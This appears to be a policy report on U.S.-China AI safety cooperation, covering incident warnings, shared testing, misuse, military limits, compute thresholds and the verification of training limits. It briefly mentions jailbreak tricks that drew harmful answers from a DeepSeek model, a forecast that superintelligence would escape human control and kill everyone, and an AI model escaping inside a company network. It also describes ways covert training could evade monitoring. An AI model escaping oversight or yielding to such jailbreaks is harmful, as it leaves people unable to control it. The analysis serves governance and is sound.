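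It is hard to tell how much credit the scholars deserve, because Bessent proposed the incident channel to He and American companies wanted something similar. During the week of the state visit, Amodei and Altman both asked the UN Security Council for shared incident reporting, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The scholars may have contributed most in Beijing, since Chinese officials can more easily accept an American proposal when their own advisers have already made it.

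It is also unclear whether scholars' work put non-state actors on the agenda. Brookings and Tsinghua had worked on the subject before Treasury Secretary Bessent made it the purpose of the talks in May. But Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model only a month earlier, and that would have worried Bessent, who was helping American banks repair their software, even if scholars had never raised the subject.

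Xiao recommended technical discussions of how to evaluate AI safety, and Bessent promised something close to that in his November speech, but there is no public sign that the two governments have exchanged any test methods. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, wrote after the Washington summit that the two countries could set up incident reporting and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. The September texts include incident reporting but not red lines.

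Neither government has adopted the scientists' red lines, agreed to register models with the other or accepted outside checks. They also have not announced the joint exercises on AI emergencies that Xiao suggested. These ideas would demand more of both governments than the incident channel, which only requires them to answer each other's calls. A ban on AI that improves itself, for example, would restrict work that the leading American companies already do and some Chinese labs are attempting.

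## Which agreements are within reach, and which are not?

The United States and China could realistically agree to compare ways of testing AI, warn each other of serious incidents and act against terrorists and criminals who misuse it. A halt to developing superintelligence is out of reach for now, and so are most limits on military AI, because each would require at least one government to give up an advantage it values. Shared thresholds for dangerous abilities fall in between. The two governments could agree on where a threshold lies much sooner than on what a company must do when its model crosses it.

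The table lists the main proposals, starting with those that demand least.

| Proposal | What each side gives up | Common interest | What could leak | Likely reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Some know-how | Safer models in both countries | Ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities | Fear of helping a rival |
| Incident warnings | Secrecy about its own failures | Not mistaking an accident for an attack | Flaws nobody has repaired yet | Embarrassment |
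| Joint action against misuse | Some freedom for its companies | Neither gains from terrorism or crime | Knowledge of weapons and of weak defences | China's reliance on open-weight models |
| Limits on military use | Speed in war | No accidental war | How each side uses AI in command | Fear that the other will cheat |
| Shared thresholds | Some control over when to release a model | Keeping the most dangerous models in check | How close each side's models are to the line | Dispute over who judges |
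| Limits on training, or a halt | The chance to win the race | Survival, if nobody can control superintelligence | Size and location of computing power | Belief that winning is worth the risk |

The order reflects how much freedom each side would lose, not how much a rival could learn. Sharing test methods restricts neither side, but it could reveal more than a promise about weapons would.

### What can rivals safely share?

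Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of safety work. They asked the same questions about each:

- Would cooperation make the world's most advanced AI more capable?
- Would it help the rival more than oneself?
- Would it expose secrets about other important technology, such as the defences of a country's computer networks?
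- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
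| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know. Joint research on verification is also fairly safe, since it is about checking claims and doesn't need to improve any model. One danger is that a rival could hide a flaw in the verification method and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

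Evaluations are riskier because testers try to bring out the most a model can do, and their methods can also help developers. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on many tasks. Shared infrastructure scores worst because if the two countries built a computing centre for safety research, one of them could also use it to develop something harmful.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements. They also leave out how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so a riskier area could still be the better choice. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend avoiding evaluations or infrastructure.

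RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also prefers protocols and incident reporting to technical work, partly because better safety technology could let China move faster on AI. If Chinese commanders trusted AI more, they might use it in weapons where it was still unreliable. American policymakers similarly feared that if they shared nuclear locks with Pakistan, it would keep its weapons at higher readiness.

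*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars to find what the two countries already agree on. It rates the overlap as strong on unreliable systems and users' lack of information about them, moderate on dangerous abilities, testing and outside audits, and weak on privacy and controls over data and computing power.

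The grades are out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and their evidence for the American side relies heavily on a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. At that time, a Chinese state think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals but classified the subject as content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Chinese policy has since moved closer to American researchers' concerns about weapons and loss of control.

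The two papers differ on testing. Siddiqui and colleagues want the governments to discuss tests for abilities that matter to national security, because both sides care about them. Bucknall and colleagues find that such tests, in biology or hacking for instance, are likely to leak specialist knowledge. Saad Siddiqui helped lead both papers, so the difference is better seen as a trade-off than a dispute. Subjects that rate well in both papers, such as reliability standards and the labelling of AI-generated content, concern less severe dangers.

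Experienced negotiators are more pessimistic than either paper. Before the September 2026 summit, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks. The former officials thought only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair open-source software, had a better than even chance of productive talks. The other six were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll is only a rough guide because Kimmel found most participants through his own contacts, but the former officials have seen more such talks fail.

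### Sharing test methods

The most modest proposal involves no bargaining. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare ways of finding and reducing a few dangers, initially hacking, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models, and China would not be pressed to give up open weights.

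The best argument for this approach is that it can survive bad relations. If each side adopts only the practices it finds useful, neither has a reason to abandon them over a quarrel about tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, in which neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. In their view, officials negotiated only when and how to announce the promise.

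Sheehan, whose idea of working "in parallel" they adopt, offers a rule of thumb for what to share. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the example shows why a small gain for a rival need not rule out sharing a technique. Sheehan also thinks the meetings would be informative. Any official can say that a government takes a danger "very seriously", but a technical discussion soon shows whether the government's experts have thought about that danger.

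In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that officials should concentrate on the most extreme risks. He compares testing AI to crash-testing cars and wants AI to meet some baseline standards before release. He thinks such talks are now possible because Chinese institutions have begun testing for the same dangers. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results were similar to Anthropic's.

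In their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer explain how to limit leaks by separating how to look for a danger from what the search finds. Suppose researchers want to know whether AI helps people make a dangerous compound. They could have people with different levels of expertise make a harmless substitute in a secure laboratory, then compare those who use AI with those who use only published literature. The two countries could discuss laboratory security and the choice of substitute, but would keep secret the prompts that got the model to help and any dangerous biological details.

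Knight and Singer apply a similar rule to safeguards. Content filters and limits on use are suitable for cooperation because they work outside the model, while methods that require access to its inner workings are not. The rule would prevent the worst leaks but not all of them, since a rival also learns what to investigate from a well-designed experiment.

A bigger weakness is that knowing how to test a model doesn't oblige a lab to do it. Chinese labs generally treat safety as a legal requirement, so American methods would probably have more effect if China's standards bodies adopted them than if company researchers heard about them.

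### Warning each other of incidents

The two governments have already agreed to create an incident channel but still have to make it work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules on what information goes to whom. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting. By January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, according to RAND, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

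Xiao recommends naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies first and building a fuller system later. She notes that governments have the authority to act in a crisis, but companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI. A contact who cannot quickly reach a company's engineers would therefore be of little use.

A hotline can go unanswered even when it works. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but China's military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could fail in the same way. Frequent messages about minor incidents might help, because staff on both sides would get used to replying before a serious one occurred.

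### Acting against terrorists and criminals

Preventing misuse by non-state actors is probably the best subject for a substantive early agreement. In Kimmel's poll, three of the four topics with the best combined scores were weapons risks from AI models, biosecurity controls on models, and dangers from non-state actors. Xiao, writing from Beijing, also considers such misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

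One proposal is for commercial suppliers of synthetic DNA in both countries to check laboratories' orders for sequences that would help someone make a dangerous virus. One contributor to ChinaFile sees a "small but genuine possibility" that the two governments will agree on such screening or on safeguards for AI models. Screening would require little from AI companies, and it would help whether a terrorist used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all. The governments would need to be careful with the list of sequences, because an attacker could also use it as a guide.

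Xiao suggests that the governments name kinds of critical infrastructure to protect from hacking and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither will accept. This is harder to achieve because it would limit the governments as well as criminals. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A list of forbidden targets, such as hospitals, would avoid arguments about intent, though each side could still deny carrying out an attack.

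Open-weight models are the hardest part of any agreement on misuse. An agreement that covered only models on companies' own servers would leave a large gap. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which common tricks for getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from an older DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Better safeguards would help against casual misuse, but not against someone able to retrain the model.

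Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore wants a non-proliferation agreement under which China would stop releasing its most powerful models with open weights. In an interview with The Wire China, he said the head of one Chinese AI company was unsure how much longer its models could stay open. Mallaby also sees a risk that Beijing would restrict such models at home but tolerate their release abroad.

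MacCarthy and Schonander think pressing China on this would be a mistake. Beijing would see it as a way to hold back Chinese companies, and Washington officially encourages American open-weight models. They are probably right about the next year or two. The subject will be harder to avoid once anyone can download a model that finds and exploits software flaws as well as Mythos does.

Xiao argues more broadly that the two countries can manage shared risks despite their distrust, although she thinks official talks probably need at least some mutual confidence to make real progress. She considers the main obstacles political and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks. In November, Washington announced its new chip rule three days before Trump and Xi met. The presidents met anyway, so a new restriction need not stop the two sides from talking. But there is no public sign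 that officials held the technical session due that month, so her advice may still hold for technical talks.

### Limits on military AI

Both countries want to avoid a war started by a machine error. But their militaries also want AI because it lets them act faster, and a force that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't.

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, expects the two governments to agree on little beyond the promise about nuclear weapons. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls nuclear weapons "a class of one" because, in his view, neither government would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. The understanding from Shenzhen doesn't refute this view, since nobody has explained what it would forbid.

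The most promising step is to add detail to the promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Each side could describe in general terms how it makes sure that a person decides, and what that person can check before acting on an AI system's warning. Too much detail would reveal how a country commands its nuclear forces and how an enemy might disrupt that command. A general description would reveal little of this and still show whether the other side had considered the problem.

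### Shared thresholds for dangerous abilities

A threshold defines when a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. For example, the two governments could agree that a model crosses the threshold if it lets people without training complete most of the steps in a harmless version of a weapons experiment. They would then have to decide what the developer must do, such as add safeguards, tell its government or keep the model off the market.

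Agreeing on how to define "red lines" for AI would require little sacrifice from either government. RAND counts them among the topics that the two sides can discuss with the least risk of leaking sensitive information, and Siddiqui and colleagues think unofficial talks have shown that the governments could reach an initial consensus on which abilities to test and where the lines might be. Agreeing on what to do when a model crosses a red line is much harder, because a government would have to hold back a profitable model while its rival might be about to release a similar one.

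The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested using the official talks to define red lines on subjects including AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander say this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase, and would wait until regular contact has restored some trust. Their caution makes sense for red lines that trigger restrictions, but it is less persuasive for definitions, which experts would need anyway to compare test results.

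Someone would also have to judge whether a model had crossed a shared threshold. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and that the American process is voluntary, contested and incomplete. Neither government could reliably apply such a threshold today.

China may also suspect that thresholds are meant to hold it back. Before the talks, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that AI safety could become another way to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. If American experts wrote the tests and American companies had the most experience of passing them, Chinese officials would have some reason to believe this. Writing the tests jointly would reduce the concern, but their precise details could leak. Bucknall and colleagues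 warn that an exact measure of a dangerous ability also gives a target to anyone trying to build that ability.

### Limits on training, or a halt

Researchers at MIRI, the American group that wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, believe that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably escape human control and kill everyone. If they are right, neither government would gain by winning the race, because its own people would probably die too. Halting would then be in each country's interest, provided it could be confident that the other had also stopped.

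The proposal would also bind both countries, which answers the objection that if the United States paused alone, China would overtake it. And it would address a danger that exchanging test methods might not prevent. Sheehan admits that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful, and that his own approach may not be enough.

A treaty could cap the number of computing operations used to train a model. Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of this kind to decide which models companies had to report, and Chinese legal scholars have proposed registering or licensing models based partly on the computing power used to train them. Capping training would be a far bigger step than requiring companies to report it. Governments would also have to lower the cap over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability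 from the same amount of computing.

Which country lost more would depend on the form of the limit. American companies would reach a fixed ceiling first and wait while Chinese companies caught up. If both countries instead stopped where they were, China would stay behind. The United States would therefore prefer a freeze and China a ceiling, and each would have most reason to refuse the version the other preferred.

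Kimmel discusses Plan A, a proposal for the two countries to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing may see such deals as a covert way to contain China's rise. Honest declarations could also expose the suppliers of Chinese companies that use smuggled American chips. For the United States, the main drawback would be losing its lead.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised a different problem in a debate with Mallaby. Nuclear weapons are easy to tell apart from civilian reactors, but the same AI model can design medicines or help make poisons. A treaty that limits all large models avoids having to separate good uses from bad ones, but it gives up more of the benefits. MIRI would reply that medicines are little use if AI kills everyone, but that argument depends entirely on its forecast that this would happen.

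Neither government accepts that forecast, and both see falling behind as a danger in itself. A halt is therefore out of reach unless their leaders change their minds, which could happen quickly. McGuire notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later they had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Supporters of a halt would be wise to have a workable text ready, though an AI crisis frightening enough to change leaders' minds might never come, or might not be survivable.

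### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Under "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He gives no detailed argument, but the rest of his article suggests one. If China also fears the most extreme risks, it should want to reduce them even if the export controls stay in place.

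There are stronger reasons to refuse the exchange. Sheehan predicts half-hearted compliance, which would not be enough for a problem that keeps changing. China could also quietly stop keeping its promises after the United States had delivered chips it could not take back. And if China could get chips in return for safety measures, it would have a reason to withhold measures it might have adopted anyway.

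Mallaby defends the trade, although he supported the controls in early 2023, when he thought they might give the United States a large lead. By 2026 he judged that China was only about six months behind, so Washington would give up little by loosening them. In return, he wants both governments to review powerful models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and to prohibit open weights for the most dangerous ones. He expects that other countries would have to follow, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

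Mallaby changed his mind after an eight-day book tour in China, where he had about 30 conversations and people kept raising AI safety without being asked. He acknowledges that this evidence is limited, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speeding up. Mallaby would not drop the controls without something in return, and he is unsure that a deal is possible.

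His argument depends on the controls being worth little, which McGuire disputes. McGuire put China eight months behind in May 2026 and estimated that it would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power that year as American companies had. He thinks much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. Nobody has tested that forecast, but he is right that if frontier models keep needing more computing power, a chip shortage will hurt China more in future than it has so far.

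A more cautious version of the trade would let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad instead of buying them, and Washington could end the service if Beijing broke its word. This would make the trade much less lopsided, but the risk of half-hearted compliance would remain. The November chip rule, however, restricted such rentals.

Another dispute is whether the United States and China can hold AI safety talks while chip export controls remain in place, without trading one for the other. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* sets out both views. Anthropic argues that if China catches up, companies in both countries will rush their products and governments will hesitate to regulate. Triolo replies that a strategy of openly denying China technology will make technical talks harder. So far neither has been proved right,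 because the talks have continued despite tighter controls but have produced very little technical work.

On balance, Washington should refuse the trade as it stands, because it would exchange something valuable and permanent for promises that Beijing could easily drop. The case for reconsidering would be much stronger if China offered a step that outsiders could see, such as no longer releasing its most dangerous models with open weights.

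### What the sceptics expect

Sceptics think Beijing will use talks to attack export controls, gain knowledge and make promises it won't keep. McGuire, the most experienced of these sceptics, also worked on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term. He thinks China complained about chips at the Geneva talks because its leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI.

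McGuire also considers China's record on arms control poor. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have partly blamed the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions. He concludes that China is very unlikely to accept limits that would stop it from catching up, and would probably break any it accepted.

Some members of Congress share these doubts. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and said talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Opinion doesn't split neatly along party lines, since Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue.

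These arguments are strong against a treaty, in which a broken promise could be disastrous, but weaker against warnings about incidents or an exchange of general test methods. China would have few promises to break and, if the experts were careful, little to steal. Mallaby adds that the United States made useful agreements with the Soviet Union without trusting it.

According to RAND's history of nuclear locks, earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the two countries cooperate on the technology, while a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. This is a reason for Washington to start talking to Beijing about AI early, since it may not know whom to contact if it waits until it urgently needs an agreement.

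McGuire favours a dialogue, as long as it covers only safety and the United States also applies "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He thinks that if China fell far enough behind and feared American AI, it would accept limits in exchange for limits on the United States. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and another self-described sceptic, similarly proposes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the United States compete as hard as it can on chips, models and markets, and that the two governments coordinate only on AI weapons and runaway AI.

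The weakest part of McGuire's plan is its prediction of how China would respond to pressure. If Chinese strategists believe that concessions ruined the Soviet Union, falling further behind could make them less willing to sign anything. When Beall mentioned in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had spent more than a decade building nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Kimmel sees the same reluctance to make agreements in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building up to equality rather than negotiating from a weaker position.

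## Could each side check that the other keeps its word?

The two governments could only partly check each other's promises. Each could probably find the other's largest data centres today and, with permission, count the chips inside. Neither could yet reliably check what those chips compute, which they would need to do to verify a limit on training. Promises to share test methods or warn of incidents need much less checking, so the two governments can make them now.

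### Which promises need checking?

If a government promises to share test methods, the other side can see whether they arrive. The sender could hold back its best ones, but the other side would lose little. Warnings need more trust, because a government could keep quiet about an incident. Still, serious incidents often become public, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, and the other side would then know that no warning had come. A promise not to release the most dangerous models with open weights would be fairly easy to check, since anyone can see a public release and test the model.

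Limits on training or military use are much harder to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. An inspector could watch a drone wait for a person's permission to fire, but its owner could change the software the next day. The oral understanding on military AI has the same problem.

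Rules on deployment fall in between. If companies had to test models before using them, an inspector would need to know that the tested model was the one in use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think basic tools for this will be available soon, but doubt that today's chips are secure enough to stop a determined government from cheating.

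### What exists and what doesn't

The table draws mainly on Scher and Thiergart and on Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

| Method | Usable now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | Miss small sites and don't show what a site computes |
| Power records | Yes, if electricity companies cooperate | Other industries use as much power |
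| Chip inventories | Yes, with access to sites and sales records | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before counting began |
| Inspections | Yes, with access | Inspectors can only visit sites they know about |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Security features inside chips | Partly | Both sides must trust the chips' makers |
| Devices that record data or electric current | Only in tests | Operators may find ways around them |
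| Re-running a sample of declared work | Only in pilots | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods at once, so that a cheater who evades one may still be caught by another. They expect that operators will be able to get around the technical devices until researchers have done much more work on them.

That work has barely started. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, even on an optimistic count. Fortune reported that the AI company employees who signed July's open letter also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI development. Harack and colleagues' five years should therefore start whenever governments begin a serious effort, rather than in 2025.

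### A site too big to hide

Suppose an agreement banned very large training runs, and one country secretly planned a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the size at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a model. Suppose also that the run lasted 100 days and each chip delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second completes about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations. Completing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time takes about 145,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, the site needs about 200 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar power requirement per chip, with about 150 megawatts for 100,000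 H100s.

This is about 20 times the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put that size at 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. They cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips has unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same equipment as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

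A large run also needs many people. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, failures would interrupt a run on 145,000 chips about three times an hour, and staff would have to be on site to make repairs. This is one reason Teague and colleagues consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place. Shipyards and cable-laying vessels would also attract attention during construction.

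But finding a site doesn't reveal its purpose, so it is much easier to hide what 145,000 chips are doing than where they are. Some American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 megawatts, so high power use doesn't prove that a site is used for AI. A government could also hide a forbidden run inside a data centre it had openly declared.

### How the check weakens

Better algorithms make the hidden site smaller. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate that the computing needed to train an equally good model falls by two-thirds each year. Chips also deliver 1.37 times as many operations per dollar each year as the year before. The last column of the table assumes, as a rough guess, that operations per unit of electricity improve at the same rate.

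| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips of today's type | Power with today's chips | Power with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 67 MW | 49 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 22 MW | 12 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7 MW | 3 MW |

On these figures, the site falls below 10 megawatts in two to three years. An agreement that restricted AI research might slow this down. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty, algorithms would improve by 50% a year and chips by 6%. At those rates, the site would take six to seven years to fall below 10 megawatts. A longer run would also allow a smaller site, since a run lasting two years would need only about 20,000 of today's chips, but it would give investigators more time to find it.

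Developers could also spread a training run over several sites, each small enough to escape notice. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that this makes runs harder to detect and shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that if the trend continues, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. But spreading the work wastes computing power, so a developer who cheats this way needs more chips in total. Rahman therefore sees tracking chips as one of the best defences.

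### Counting chips and visiting sites

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors recorded each chip at the factory, they could later check that it was where its owner said. China's chip factories would have to accept the same monitoring.

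Chips that companies have already sold are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that companies have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think much of the rest is traceable too, but that about a million chips may remain unaccounted for, enough for nearly seven runs like the one in the example. The strictest treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor groups of more than 16 H100s, and satellites cannot find groups that small.

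Governments could start inspections without new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. But inspectors who only count chips can be fooled, as the American officer was by dummy servers in Southeast Asia. Inspectors would also need to test some chips and return with little warning.

Access is the main political obstacle. American companies would worry about Chinese inspectors stealing their models, and China's military would not want Americans in its data centres. The Institute for Progress warns that without better technology, a reliable agreement would need large-scale inspections or data centre closures, so an attempt to control the pace of AI development could in practice pause it.

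### Recording what chips compute

A meter outside a chip might show what the chip is doing without revealing the owner's secrets. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. The owner was allowed to leave the chip idle or use a model to answer requests, but not to train one. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work, then used software to look for anything different. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

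The result is impressive, but it comes from one chip and a very small model. At the same rate, 145,000 chips would produce more than 16,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large hidden run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. More seriously, the method relies on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the owner corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and still appear to work normally.

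Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power meters alone limit hidden computing only weakly, but that re-running the declared work helps considerably.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. A device would compute short digital fingerprints of this data and give inspectors only the fingerprints, while the owner kept the original data. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints at random and have a secure facility check that the matching data came from declared work.

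The inspectors would not need to check every record. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 at random would give them about a 96% chance of catching the owner (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The device doesn't stop secret training, but it should make it hard to send the results out over the network. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried them out on a disk.

As of June 2026 this device was only a design, though a small team of engineers might build a demonstration within months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two related projects. Amodo is building a pilot that records data on a rack of H200s and re-runs some of the work. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo has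 a commercial interest in the field, but hostile testing of this kind is what the field most needs.

Features built into the chips could reveal more than external devices could, but each country would have to trust chips designed by the other's companies. External devices would avoid some of this problem because engineers from both countries could examine them together.

### People who know

Whistleblowers could expose almost any kind of cheating, and relying on them requires no new technology. The chance that someone reports a forbidden project rises with the number of people who know about it. If 300 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A government would also choose loyal people for the project, so the real chances could be much lower.

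Limits on research would depend especially on informants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that secret AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. It recommends anonymous channels for informants, alongside interviews and traditional spying.

Whistleblowing would probably work better against the United States than against China, where people have few ways to expose a broken promise. Washington would therefore have to rely more on its intelligence agencies, and Beijing might regard their work as ordinary espionage. Even in the United States, a whistleblower who leaked classified information could go to prison.

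### Incidents at sea

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. Their navies negotiated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to practical discussion by naval staff away from political attention. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side promised to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. They also agreed to exchange information about incidents through naval attachés and to meet every year to review compliance. In 1973 they promised not to make mock attacks on each other's civilian ships.

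There were no inspectors, but each navy could see what the other did at sea and complain at the annual meeting. The number of incidents fell substantially in the first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2016), though better relations in the 1970s probably helped. The Americans took a complaint about a 1980 incident involving the landing ship Harlan County to that year's review in Moscow, even though relations were bad. The U.S. Navy reports that the two sides were still holding reviews in 2018. But the agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past an American destroyer in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

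The US-Soviet naval agreement is the best precedent for the incident channel, because it didn't require either navy to give up any ships and gave specialists a regular place to complain. But both crews witness a near-collision at sea, whereas an AI model could escape inside one company's network without the other country noticing. China and the United States signed a similar agreement on maritime consultation in 1998, but it was much less protected from politics than the Soviet one. China cancelled the meetings in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and they did not resume until 2024.

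### Nuclear inspections

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged data and inspected each other's bases at short notice. In the first year, each side carried out 18 inspections, the maximum allowed, and they exchanged 1,800 notifications about their forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests inspecting data centres in a similar way.

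The New START checks worked for years between governments that deeply distrusted each other, but they stopped when relations collapsed. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* explains that both sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and that Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Russia later offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. The United States did not reply, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

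Counting chips is much like counting missiles, except that there are millions of chips and private companies own most of them. But a count doesn't show how the chips are used, and unlike a missile, a chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.

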